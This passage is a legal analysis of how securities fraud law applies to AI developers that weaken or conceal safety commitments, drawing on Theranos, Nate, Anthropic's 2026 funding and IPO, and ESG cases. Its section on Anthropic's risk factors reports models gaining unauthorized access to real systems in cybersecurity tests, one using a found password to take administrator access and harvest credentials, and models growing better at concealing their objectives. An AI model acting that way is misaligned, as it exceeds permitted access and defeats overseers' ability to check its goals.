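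California law gives investors a claim that is much easier to prove than one under Rule 10b-5. Section 25401 of the state's Corporations Code prohibits roughly the same conduct when the sale takes place in California, and section 25501 lets a buyer or seller undo the deal without proving reliance or intent. The defendant is not liable if it proves that it took reasonable care and did not know of the falsehood, or that the plaintiff already knew the truth. Another section voids waivers of the law's protections by people acquiring securities. The main limit is that the plaintiff must have dealt directly with the defendant, so someone who bought a developer's shares from a former employee could not sue the developer under section 25501.

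| Claim over a private deal | Intent or recklessness | Reliance | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private suit under Rule 10b-5 | Required | Required | The investor must have suffered a loss |
| California section 25501 | Not required, though reasonable care is a defense | Not required | The parties must have dealt directly with each other |
| Breach of the purchase agreement | Not required | Depends on the state | It covers only what the contract guarantees |
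| SEC action under section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act | Not required, since negligence is enough | Not required | It covers frauds on buyers but not on sellers |

### Theranos and Nate

The SEC brings fraud cases against private companies. The best known is against Theranos, a blood-testing company whose shares never traded publicly. According to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), the company raised more than $700 million by claiming that its portable analyzer could run comprehensive tests on drops of blood from a finger. The device could run only a few tests, and Theranos ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. The company also claimed that it would generate more than $100 million in revenue in 2014, but it generated a little over $100,000.

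Theranos and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, settled the SEC's allegations without admitting or denying them. Holmes paid $500,000, returned 18.9 million shares, gave up voting control and accepted a ten-year ban from running a public company. An SEC official said there is "no exemption" for companies that are non-public or still developing their product. The agency said Theranos had misled investors partly through media articles. An AI developer's false public remarks about safety could likewise matter in a private funding round.

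Juries convicted Holmes and the company's former president, Ramesh Balwani, of wire fraud, a crime that doesn't depend on securities law. In *United States of America v. Elizabeth A. Holmes* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions, the sentences and an order to repay $452 million. The court thought the trial judge should have considered what the investors' shares were still worth after the truth emerged, but found that this made no difference because the investors had lost everything they put in. Law360's *USA v. Holmes et al* reports that in March 2026 a judge cut a year from Holmes's sentence of eleven years and three months. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

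A more recent case concerns Nate, a start-up with a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. The SEC (2025) alleged in a complaint against the founder, Albert Saniger, that he raised more than $42 million from investors between 2019 and 2022. Contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were allegedly entering the orders by hand.

One venture fund checked Nate's automation claims before investing. In February 2020 a fund employee asked Saniger how often a human had to step in. He allegedly replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time for the company's target customers. The fund had also tried the app, and the purchase went through. About five weeks later it invested $4 million. The SEC says people were completing virtually every order at the time, and engineers stood by during demonstrations to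 make sure investors' test purchases worked. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a second round of about $34 million, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares that month.

After a news article in June 2022 cast doubt on its AI, Nate failed to raise another round. It closed in January 2023, and its shareholders got nothing back.

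Saniger has pleaded not guilty to parallel criminal charges, and a $250,000 bond allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025). In June, Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) described both cases as in their early stages, with no ruling on whether the allegations are true. The criminal court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for 5 November. The firm expects this to be the first case over false AI claims to approach trial, since defendants in earlier ones settled or pleaded guilty.

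### Claims about a product and changes of policy

In the cases Quinn Emanuel surveys, the company claimed that its technology could do something that it either could not do or did only by means the company hid. Stimwave, a medical-device start-up, allegedly sold an implant with a component that was a non-functioning piece of plastic. None of the cases involved a company that sincerely adopted a policy and later changed it.

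A developer could still commit the same kind of fraud about its safety work. Suppose an investor asks how many of a company's released models have been through its biological weapons tests, and the chief executive says all of them when only half have. That is very close to the allegation against Saniger. The false answer concerns a fact that someone inside the company could have quickly checked, and it mattered to the investor.

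An abandoned promise to pause is harder to fit into this pattern. The promise was not false when the company made it, if the company intended to keep it. Investors also received shares in a company that has the technology it described. Investors in Theranos and Nate lost nearly everything when the truth came out, whereas a developer that abandons a costly promise may become more valuable.

The Nate complaint comes closest to the problem of a changed policy in its account of the second round. The SEC alleged that when Saniger sought more money from two earlier investors, he did not correct what he had told them the first time. AI developers also return to the same funds repeatedly. A fund that heard about a pause commitment in one round may assume that it still stands in the next, and the new sale gives the fund a new transaction to sue over. But Saniger's earlier statements were allegedly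 false from the start, so he had a duty to correct them. If a developer's promise was sincere, the fund would need to rely on the disputed duty to update or on a new statement that the company's silence had made misleading.

### The SEC's inquiry into OpenAI

In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was investigating whether OpenAI had misled investors. OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and he had returned within days. The SEC sent the company a subpoena that December and was examining Altman's internal communications.

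The SEC's inquiry does not appear to have led to charges, and the agency has announced no findings. In March 2024 OpenAI published the conclusions of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the board. The firm found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the company's finances or its statements to investors. Because OpenAI commissioned the review, it is not a substitute for an SEC finding, but nothing public contradicts its conclusion about statements to investors.

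The SEC demanded documents from a private company within weeks of its board's complaint that the chief executive was hiding things from directors. No fall in a share price prompted the demand, and the complaint did not show that the chief executive had misled shareholders. A developer could face the same demand if its safety staff or directors publicly accuse it of breaking its promises, and the documents might show why it really changed a policy.

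Staff can also take concerns to the SEC. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the agency about OpenAI's employment agreements, which they said discouraged people from going to regulators. An SEC rule prohibits companies from impeding reports to the agency, which has enforced the rule against privately held companies. In 2023, for example, the energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

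### Anthropic's February 2026 funding round

Anthropic announced on 12 February 2026 that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Twelve days later it published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. The timing makes this a useful illustration of the law, but the investors in the example are invented and it is not an allegation against Anthropic.

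If a fund that invested $100 million in the round now claimed that it had relied on the pause commitment, it would first have to identify a misleading statement. Version 2.2 of the policy, in force on 12 February, stated the commitment without qualification at the front and put the exception for reckless rivals in footnote 17. That text accurately described Anthropic's policy on that date, so the fund would have to argue that a company implies it isn't about to replace its current policy by showing that policy to investors. The fund's case would be much stronger if someone at the company had told the fund directly that no change was planned.

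The next question is what Anthropic's leaders knew when the fund became legally bound to buy, which may not have been the day of the announcement. If they had already approved the new policy, the company would resemble Quaker Oats, which kept quiet about its debt guideline while planning to exceed it. If they approved it only afterwards, there was no decision to conceal. The fund would more likely argue that the policy was being drafted but had not yet been approved. Companies seldom rewrite a whole policy in twelve days, so the fund's lawyers would look for a draft. They would have to show that the change was probable enough and important enough to be material under *Basic*, and that the people who dealt with investors knew about it, which may be difficult because the executives negotiating a funding round are not always the ones drafting the safety policy.

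To prove reliance, the fund would need something like a memo to its investment committee that treated the pause commitment as a reason to buy. If the memo mentioned only revenue growth, the claim would probably fail. The fund's lawyers would also have to explain why footnote 17 did not deter it, and say whether anyone had asked if the policy was under review. If Anthropic had shown the fund a draft of the revised policy before closing, the fund was not deceived, however little the public knew.

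The fund's greatest obstacle would be proving a loss. Anthropic put its annualized revenue at $14 billion when it announced the round, and took in more than that in the third quarter alone, so a stake bought in February has very probably gained value. If the stake had lost value, the fund would still have to show that the absence of the promise caused the loss. Investors seeking a return would, if anything, pay more for a company that no longer has to stop work when its rivals don't. California's remedy of undoing the purchase would not help either, because the fund would have to give up its shares for only the original price plus interest.

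An employee who sold shares that month could have a stronger claim. If she sold $1 million of stock because she expected a long pause to hold the company back, and news of the coming change would have raised the price by 3%, she lost $30,000, far less than a federal fraud case costs. She and her colleagues would also struggle to bring a class action, because each would have to prove that they had personally relied on the promise.

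California law might change her position completely. If the company had bought her shares in California and misled her about the policy, she could seek to undo the sale by returning the price and taking back shares that are now worth much more. She would not have to prove reliance or intent. If an outside fund had bought the shares, she would have no such claim against the company. A developer that wants to limit its liability therefore has good reason to tell staff about a planned policy change before it buys back their shares, even if it tells no one else.

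The SEC would not need to prove reliance or loss. For misleading statements to buyers, it could use section 17(a)(2) and prove only negligence. It would still need to prove a material misstatement or half-truth, and it has never brought a case like this one.

### Explaining in private

A public explanation may seem unnecessary if the fund in the example could have learned of the change by asking. The funds that finance AI developers employ lawyers and technical advisers, negotiate for weeks and often have a continuing right to information. They can demand a fuller account of a policy change, including its effect on launch dates, than any company would put on its website.

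Theranos shows the danger of relying too much on investors' own checks. A Pfizer representative testified that the company's answers to technical questions had seemed evasive, and Pfizer had no meaningful dealings with it after 2008. Yet investors kept buying shares for years, some of them reassured by reports bearing Pfizer's logo, which Elizabeth Holmes had added herself, according to the Ninth Circuit. Pfizer had found the problem but had no obligation to tell investors. A sceptic can bet against a listed company's shares and publish the reasons, but there is rarely a way to bet against private shares, and investors who already own them usually want to keep bad news about the company quiet.

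After Theranos collapsed, legal scholars including Elizabeth Pollman and Verity Winship examined how antifraud law applies to private companies. In *Private Company Lies* (2020), Pollman argued that courts and scholars had developed antifraud law mainly with listed companies in mind, leaving huge private markets with little scrutiny. She accepted that many private investors are sophisticated and can bear large losses, but pointed out that lies by private companies also hurt other shareholders and stakeholders and divert money from better businesses. She called for more public oversight and enforcement.

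The case for more enforcement is persuasive when a company lies about its product, because the money it attracts is wasted, but less so when a developer abandons a safety promise. Investors may still have sound financial reasons to fund that developer, and the people with the most reason to object may own no shares. Rule 10b-5 was written to protect investors, so more enforcement would help these people only indirectly, if developers found it simplest to tell everyone what they had to tell investors.

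Private developers often won't find it simplest to publish the explanation they give investors. The SEC's Regulation FD generally bars listed companies from giving important information to favoured investors without publishing it, but the rule does not apply to private companies. A private developer can put a candid memo about its new safety policy in a confidential data room, have every buyer acknowledge receipt, and publish only one bland sentence. As long as that sentence is not misleading, the developer has met its obligations to those buyers.

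This arrangement serves employees worst. If a private company issues more than $10 million of securities to its staff in a year under the usual exemption, Rule 701, it must give them financial statements and a description of the risks. A large fund can negotiate for much more, and the requirement applies when employees receive shares, not when they sell them. Many will learn about a policy change from the company's public blog.

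This gives a developer one practical reason to keep its public and private explanations consistent. If a company tells investors in a data-room memo that a pause would have made it miss its autumn launch, but writes in a blog post that launch dates did not affect its decision, an employee who sold shares after reading the post has a false statement to sue over. The memo would be her best evidence, and every fund in the round would have a copy.

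## Developers with publicly traded shares

An employee who sues over shares she sold in a private developer has to prove that a misleading blog post influenced her decision to sell. If the developer is publicly traded, a court will usually presume that it did. A developer that goes public must also publish a long account of its risks before the sale, and it is liable for errors in that account even if they were innocent. It must then report to investors every quarter. These rules help investors less when the complaint is about a dropped safety promise, because private plaintiffs can recover only what they lost through the deception, and dropping the promise may have made them money.

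### Anthropic's offering and Section 11

Anthropic had not set a price or decided how many shares to offer when it filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, and it could not sell any until the statement took effect (Anthropic, 2026). The statement took effect on 18 November, and Anthropic priced 980 million shares that day at $83 each, or about $81.3 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). The company was selling about $79.4 billion of these and existing shareholders just under $2 billion. The banks running the sale had 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares, worth another $12.2 billion. Anthropic expected trading to begin on Nasdaq on 19 November and the sale to close the next day.

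Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 gives people who buy shares in such an offering an unusually strong claim. They can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that SEC rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them or, normally, that they relied on the misstatement or omission. The company's main defenses are that the buyer already knew the truth or that something else caused the loss. Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can also escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed what the company had written.

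That defense gives the banks a reason to press a company about its safety policy. Before selling Anthropic's shares, a careful underwriter would have wanted to know why the company rewrote its policy in February and whether it planned to do so again. But underwriters ask these questions in private, and a company can answer them without telling the public anything more.

Under Section 11, a buyer can recover the difference between what she paid, up to the $83 offering price, and what the shares were worth when she sued, or the price she got if she had already sold them. If Anthropic's shares trade at $90, she recovers nothing. If they fall to $60, the total loss on the 980 million shares is $22.5 billion. The company could reduce that sum by proving that other factors caused part of the fall. If a slump in all AI shares explained $15 of the $23 fall, the most that buyers could recover would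 be about $7.8 billion. Under Rule 10b-5, the investor has to prove what caused the fall.

Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), a case about a company that had listed registered and unregistered shares on the same day. In a conventional offering, insiders usually agree not to sell for some months, so early buyers can easily prove where their shares came from. Once insiders start selling, a new buyer may be unable to tell whether her shares came from the offering.

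Section 11's most useful feature for safety policies may be that it can create liability for silence. After *Macquarie*, failing to discuss a known trend does not by itself violate Rule 10b-5(b), but the same failure in a registration statement can violate Section 11. A developer that sells shares to the public while preparing to stop releasing models would struggle to deny that the halt was a known uncertainty about its revenue.

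Anthropic's timetable shows why the date of a decision can matter. Its registration statement took effect on 18 November, and on 30 November CNN reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. If Anthropic decided on the pause between those dates, omitting it did not make the registration statement misleading. If executives had largely settled on the pause before the offering, a buyer could argue that a general warning about delays was not enough. Section 11 protects buyers' money, so an undisclosed decision to slow down for safety can create the same liability as one to take more risk.

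### What Anthropic told buyers about safety

*Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's registration statement with the 15,600 in Meta's. Some of these risk factors describe particular events. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

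That last sentence is the kind of claim Section 11 covers best, because it is specific and someone with the test logs could check it. If engineers had found such evidence and the executives who signed the registration statement had never heard about it, buyers would have no fraud claim against those executives but could still have a Section 11 claim against the company.

Other passages describe limits on what the company can know or do. Anthropic warned that its models increasingly perform its research, including its safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. According to Nolan, it also wrote that some models had become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Mills quotes a further warning that capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than the company can develop and implement safety measures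 to match. An investor who read these passages would have trouble claiming later that Anthropic had promised safeguards would always keep pace.

The Responsible Scaling Policy is separate from the registration statement, which is the only document Section 11 covers. Companies also ordinarily state in the prospectus that it does not include their websites. A false sentence in a safety framework therefore creates Section 11 liability only if the company repeats it or relies on it in the offering documents, though Rule 10b-5 covers the sentence in the framework either way.

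Anthropic has also divided its safety commitments between two documents. On its voluntary commitments page, the company says it uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, the California statute on large developers. It calls the Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary safety policy", which expresses its view of best practice as AI develops, even where that differs from the law. Readers can tell from this wording that the policy may change. The wording may also affect who is owed an explanation. If California's duty to justify changes applies only to the compliance framework, Anthropic could rewrite the voluntary policy without triggering that duty.

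Someone who bought shares in November could hardly complain about the February rewrite, because Anthropic had announced it almost nine months earlier. The buyer would need to find something in the registration statement implying that the old promise was still in force. Mowshowitz read the filing as meaning the opposite, that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did.

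### Warning about something that has already happened

A company can describe a risk accurately and still mislead investors by writing that it "could" happen when it already has. Two cases from the Ninth Circuit, which covers Anthropic's home state, show how.

In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Its lawyers and policy staff warned executives in a memo that disclosure would probably bring regulatory scrutiny. Google's parent, Alphabet, had already told investors in its annual report that privacy problems could damage its business. In its next two quarterly reports, it wrote that these risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug in October, and the share price fell. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that investors could sue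 over the quarterly reports. Alphabet had fixed the bug before filing them, but the court thought the news could still matter to investors while Facebook was under scrutiny for its handling of users' data. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The other case involved Facebook, which warned in its 2016 annual report that third parties might misuse its users' data. It already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained data on many of them. Facebook argued that it was warning about harm to its business, which the misuse had not yet caused. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *In re Facebook* (2023), because investors could reasonably have read the warning to mean that the misuse itself had not happened. The Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling, heard argument, and in November 2024 dismissed the case without deciding it.

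Other courts have been less receptive. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), investors complained that the owner of KFC had warned about food safety problems without revealing that some of its Chinese suppliers' chicken had failed tests for drug residues. The Sixth Circuit thought a reasonable investor would infer little about a company's current safety from a warning about future harm.

Anthropic's lawyers appear to have drafted with *Alphabet* and *Facebook* in mind. The company said that the cybersecurity incidents had occurred, and it wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company wrote that regulators "have and could continue to" use its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny. A nearby warning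 that any safety incident "could prove significantly damaging" mentions no past incident, but it probably misleads nobody because the same filing describes several.

The quarterly reports in *Alphabet* are the closest precedent for an undisclosed change of safety policy. Suppose a listed developer tells investors in its annual report that weaker safeguards could drive customers away. In May it secretly stops running one of its two main tests for dangerous capabilities, and in August it reports no material change in its risk factors. A private developer could have avoided the subject, but the listed company has to file the August report, and investors will argue that it told them its safety risks were the same as before. They would still have to prove that ending the test was material.

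### Quarterly reports and protected promises

Anthropic's first annual report is due by the end of March 2027. After that, it will file three quarterly reports a year, in which it must disclose material changes to its risk factors. Its chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each report. A listed company must also report certain events within four business days. These include amendments to the code of ethics for its senior executives, but not changes to an AI safety policy. Even when it amends the code of ethics, the company only has to describe the amendment, not justify it.

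As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also owes its stockholders a periodic statement on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures on this describe effort more than results, and wants the company to publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the harm its products could do to others. Anthropic has a reason to be wary of publishing more documents like that, as it warned investors that its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation".

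After its initial public offering, however, Anthropic can use the safe harbor that Congress created in 1995 to defend new forward-looking statements, because it now files reports with the SEC. The safe harbor excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so it does not protect the plans in Anthropic's registration statement. The statute defines forward-looking statements to include management's plans and objectives for future operations, which would seem to cover a promise to pause training.

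A safe harbor protects a forward-looking statement from private suits if the company accompanied it with meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. In *In re Cutera* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that either condition is enough, so good warnings protect a statement regardless of what the executives knew. Taken literally, this would let a listed developer promise to pause with no intention of doing so, explain carefully why it might not pause, and avoid liability to investors. A judge might well refuse to go that far, because courts have held that warnings are not meaningful when they omit something important that has already happened. A secret decision never to pause would be a good example. The safe harbor also does not cover statements about present facts, such as how many models the company has tested, and it does not apply to suits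 by the SEC.

### Goldman Sachs and the price of generic statements

The fraud-on-the-market presumption makes large class actions possible, because shareholders don't each have to prove that they relied on the misstatement. The presumption depends on the misstatement having distorted the share price. In *Halliburton v. Erica P. John Fund* (2014), the Supreme Court allowed companies to defeat it before trial by showing that the misstatement didn't affect the price.

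Investors often reply that the misstatement kept the price from falling. On this theory, a misstatement can affect the price without moving it on the day the company makes it, and the size of the effect appears when the truth comes out. The litigation against Goldman Sachs tested the limits of this argument.

Goldman had told investors that it had "extensive procedures and controls" to deal with conflicts of interest, and that integrity and honesty were at the heart of its business. In April 2010 the SEC sued the bank for selling a mortgage investment called Abacus without telling buyers that a hedge fund betting against it had helped to choose its contents. Goldman's shares fell by about 13% that day. Shareholders argued that the bank's reassuring statements had kept the share price artificially high.

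In *Goldman Sachs Group v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider how generic a statement is when deciding whether it affected the share price. The Court doubted that a later fall in the price could measure the statement's effect when the news that lowered the price did not match the statement. For example, a company might say that it has faith in its business model and later report disappointing quarterly earnings. The earnings may lower the price, but they do not really correct the remark about the business model. The Court still left Goldman with the burden of proving that its statements had no effect on the price.

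Goldman met that burden in 2023. The Second Circuit asked what would have happened if the bank had told the truth in equally general terms, for example by admitting that its procedures for handling conflicts had weaknesses. The shareholders could not show that this would have moved the price as much as a detailed fraud complaint from the SEC. Goldman also identified 36 earlier dates when the press reported on its conflicts and its shares did not fall significantly. The court ended the class action 13 years after investors filed it.

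On the cover of its registration statement, Anthropic describes its corporate structure as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". If a model later caused a disaster because of a skipped test, investors would struggle to show that news of the skipped test corrected that phrase. They would have a much stronger case if the company had said that it runs the test on every model. Similarly, a report that the company trained a model past a defined threshold would closely match an earlier promise to pause there.

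### When a weaker policy raises the price

Suppose Northmere, the invented developer worth $200 billion, is listed and has 2 billion shares trading at $100. It has secretly dropped its promise to pause, and investors think the promise still stands. Dropping it has added $3.6 billion ($1.80 a share) to the expected cost of accidents, but has saved an expected $4.5 billion ($2.25 a share) by removing the risk of a pause. If investors knew, each share would be worth $100.45, so those who sell at $100 lose $0.45 a share.

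Someone who bought 1,000 shares after the secret change paid $100,000 for shares worth $100,450, so she gains $450 when the news gets out and the price adjusts. Even if Northmere lied to her deliberately, she has no damages under Rule 10b-5, because she did not overpay and lost nothing. Overpaying would not be enough by itself either. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a buyer must also show that the misrepresentation caused her an economic loss.

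The person who sold her the shares lost the $450 and could sue as the sellers in *Basic* did. If investors had sold 500 million shares in that period, their combined loss would be $225 million. But they would need to show that the secret had affected the price, and a rise of 0.45% is far too small to detect when the shares typically move by 2% a day. At a diversified company worth $3 trillion, the same change would be worth 0.03% of the share price.

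If the news instead angered customers and the price fell to $97 as a result, buyers would lose up to $3 a share. In 1995, Congress capped damages in such cases at the difference between what the investor paid and the average price over the 90 days after the truth emerged. If Northmere's shares averaged $99 over those days, a buyer who had paid $100 and kept her shares could recover no more than $1.

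### After an accident

Buyers have a much better claim if the concealed risk leads to a disaster. Suppose a year after Northmere drops its promise, one of its models helps attackers shut down a power grid. The attack costs the company $120 billion, or $60 a share, and reporters discover that Northmere had abandoned the safeguard that might have prevented it. Investors who bought 500 million shares at about $100 after the secret change now hold shares worth about $40. Many courts accept that a fall in price can count as a loss from fraud when a risk the company concealed comes to pass. The Ninth Circuit held in *First Solar* (2018) that a company can be liable even if the market never learns of the fraud, as long as the facts it concealed caused the loss.

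The difficult question is how much of the $60 Northmere should pay.

| What the buyers recover | Per share | For 500 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fall in price | $60 | $30 billion |
| The share of the fall that matches the added risk | $36 | $18 billion |
| What the added risk was worth when they bought | $1.80 | $0.9 billion |
| The same, minus the benefit of not having to pause | $0 | $0 |

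The $36 figure comes from the change in probability. The chance of such an accident was 2% under the old policy and 5% under the new one, so three-fifths of the risk came from the change. Buyers had accepted the other two-fifths. The lower figures follow from the usual measure of damages, the amount the buyer overpaid on the day she bought. I-told-you-so damages of $60 are based on the assumption that she would not have bought the shares had she known the truth, but she might have bought them for $1.80 less.

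The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, faced almost this problem after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of April 2010, which killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Investors who had bought BP's shares before the spill said the company had exaggerated its safety reforms and so hidden the risk of a disaster. They wanted to recover their losses from the fall in price that followed. In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), the court refused to let them sue as a class because their method of calculating damages assumed that none of them would have bought the shares if BP had been honest. Some would have bought anyway and accepted a somewhat higher risk. The court did allow a class action by people who had bought after the explosion, when BP was allegedly understating how much oil was leaking. BP settled that claim for $175 million.

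Many buyers of AI shares would probably also have accepted a somewhat higher risk. That makes *Ludlow* a serious obstacle to a class action over a weakened safety policy, though courts in California do not have to follow it.

Investors in Massey Energy did better. In April 2010 an explosion at the company's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had told investors that its safety record was better than the industry average, and had published accident rates to support this. The investors alleged that the rates were false, and they settled for $265 million after a federal judge let their suit continue. Investors could make a similar claim against an AI developer that published a misleading count of safety incidents, but not against one that had only dropped a promise, because they would have no false number to challenge.

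### What investors have sued over so far

According to *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), a study by the consulting firm CRA, investors filed 87 class actions over statements about AI between 2021 and March 2026. They filed 9 in 2023, 23 in 2024 and 21 in 2025. The most common allegation, in 67 of the cases, was that the company had misrepresented demand for its AI products or the money it could make from them. Investors accused 37 companies of exaggerating what their AI could do, and 25 of hiding its limitations or failures. Some suits included several of these allegations.

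Section 11 claims appeared in 22 of the suits and were more common each year than in securities class actions generally. Few defendants resembled the leading AI developers. The median company was worth $4.1 billion when the alleged deception began. Only five companies were worth more than $200 billion, and none of them faced a Section 11 claim.

*Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, by Shah, Riper and Nasta, used a narrower definition and counted 51 suits filed from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 33 involved exaggerated capabilities, 18 involved undisclosed risks or limitations, and six involved an algorithm that had failed and damaged the business. One of those six concerned a security scanner that allegedly missed certain weapons.

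Several of these suits involve safety, but nearly always as a claim about how well a product works. Investors in Tesla and General Motors challenged statements about self-driving cars, and Shah and colleagues describe the suits as product liability claims repackaged as securities fraud. Law360 reviewed nine rulings, all of which dismissed at least part of the case, but nine are too few to calculate a separate dismissal rate for safety claims. One of the surviving claims against General Motors concerned statements about how much human help its cars needed, which resemble what a developer might write about oversight in a safety framework.

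The eight settlements that Shah and colleagues found had a median of about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions generally. The average was higher, at $33 million, because TuSimple, a developer of self-driving trucks, paid $189 million. Without that settlement, the average would be about $10.7 million.

TuSimple's case is also the closest to a suit over an AI developer's safety practices. In April 2022 one of its trucks veered across an Arizona highway and hit a concrete barrier. Investors alleged that TuSimple had overstated its commitment to safety, had rushed its testing to beat competitors, and had a culture that suppressed safety concerns. They also accused it of hiding its dealings with a related company, so the settlement amount can't be attributed to the safety allegations alone. Still, it suggests that investors can get a large sum when an accident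 undermines a company's statements about safety.

Neither count has a category for safety frameworks, and investors do not appear to have brought a class action over a developer's decision to weaken one. The lack of suits is weak evidence about the law, because Anthropic had no public shareholders until November 2026 and OpenAI still has none. Google and Microsoft have many, but class actions usually follow a sharp fall in share price, which a change to one framework is unlikely to cause.

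### Arbitration in place of class actions

Some companies may soon be able to avoid class actions by requiring shareholders to arbitrate. An arbitrator hears disputes in private, and the company can require each investor to bring a claim alone. Companies going public want to choose the day their registration statement takes effect, and for years the SEC used its control over that timing to discourage them from including an arbitration clause. In September 2025 the agency announced that such a clause would no longer influence its timing decisions.

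State law may still prevent a company from requiring arbitration. Delaware amended its corporate statute in 2025 to require that shareholders be able to bring claims of this kind in at least one court in the state. This seems to rule out mandatory arbitration for Delaware companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company. SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, is incorporated in Texas, which has no equivalent express ban. An AI company that wanted an arbitration clause could also reincorporate in a state that allows one.

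An arbitration clause would make little difference to the largest funds. An investor with 10 million Northmere shares and a loss of $1.80 on each has an $18 million claim, which is worth arbitrating. Someone with 100 shares has lost $180 and would need a class action to recover it. Arbitration would also keep most of the evidence private, including any board papers on why the company changed its policy. The clause would not bind the SEC, which could still sue in open court.

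## What regulators punished in ESG-washing cases

The risk a developer faces from the SEC depends on which cases the agency chooses to bring, and it does not appear to have brought one over an AI safety framework. The closest comparison is its cases about ESG-washing, which means overstating a company's or fund's environmental, social or governance practices. Like safety frameworks, ESG policies are largely voluntary and mix claims about what a company does with hopes about what it will do.

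| Respondent and year of settlement | What it told investors or clients | What was untrue or missing | Provisions | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNY Mellon Investment Adviser, 2022 | Its funds' investments went through an ESG quality review | Many had no review | Advisers Act, sections 206(2) and 206(4); Investment Company Act, section 34(b) | $1.5 million |
| Goldman Sachs Asset Management, 2022 | Analysts used an ESG questionnaire to help choose shares | They often completed it after choosing them | Advisers Act, section 206(4), compliance rule only | $4 million |
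| Vale, 2023 | All its dams had stability certificates | It allegedly obtained certificates with data it knew to be unreliable | The SEC alleged breaches of Rule 10b-5, Securities Act section 17(a) and reporting rules, but gave up the claims of intentional fraud | $55.9 million |
| DWS, 2023 | Its analysts had to consider ESG factors in their research | It had no adequate way to check that they did | Advisers Act, sections 206(2) and 206(4) | $19 million |
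| Keurig, 2024 | Tests had validated that its coffee pods "can be effectively recycled" | Two large recyclers did not intend to accept them | Securities Exchange Act, section 13(a) | $1.5 million |
| WisdomTree, 2024 | Three funds excluded all fossil fuel and tobacco companies | The funds held some | Advisers Act, sections 206(2) and 206(4); Investment Company Act, section 34(b) | $4 million |
| Invesco, 2024 | 70% to 94% of its parent's assets were "ESG integrated" | The figure included index funds that ignored ESG | Advisers Act, sections 206(2) and 206(4) | $17.5 million |

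All seven settled without admitting the SEC's findings or allegations. The cases are therefore better evidence of what the agency was willing to charge than of what a court would have decided.

### Vale's dam certificates

Vale, a Brazilian company and one of the world's largest iron ore producers, stores its mining waste behind dams. On 25 January 2019 its dam at Brumadinho collapsed, killing 270 people. Vale's market value fell by more than $4 billion.

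The SEC sued Vale in April 2022. Vale had told investors that it followed the "strictest international practices" in evaluating dam safety and that 100% of its dams were certified as stable (O'Melveny, *Mining Company Agrees to Pay US$56 Million*, 2023). It made these claims in voluntary sustainability reports, investor presentations and webinars, and also in its SEC filings (Cooley PubCo, 2023).

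Vale had declarations certifying its dams, and the SEC's complaint was about how it got them. According to *SEC v. Vale S.A*, a summary in NYU SEED's database of enforcement cases, the agency alleged that Vale knowingly used unreliable laboratory data, concealed information from its safety auditors, and removed auditors who threatened its ability to get the declarations. Shearman's *Brazilian Mining Company To Pay $55.9 Million To Settle SEC Charges* places the allegedly fraudulent declarations between August 2016 and the month of the collapse.

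An AI developer could mislead investors in the same way by telling them that outside evaluators had approved its safeguards. If it had withheld its worst test results from the evaluators, or replaced one who objected, the approval would be real but would not mean what investors thought it meant.

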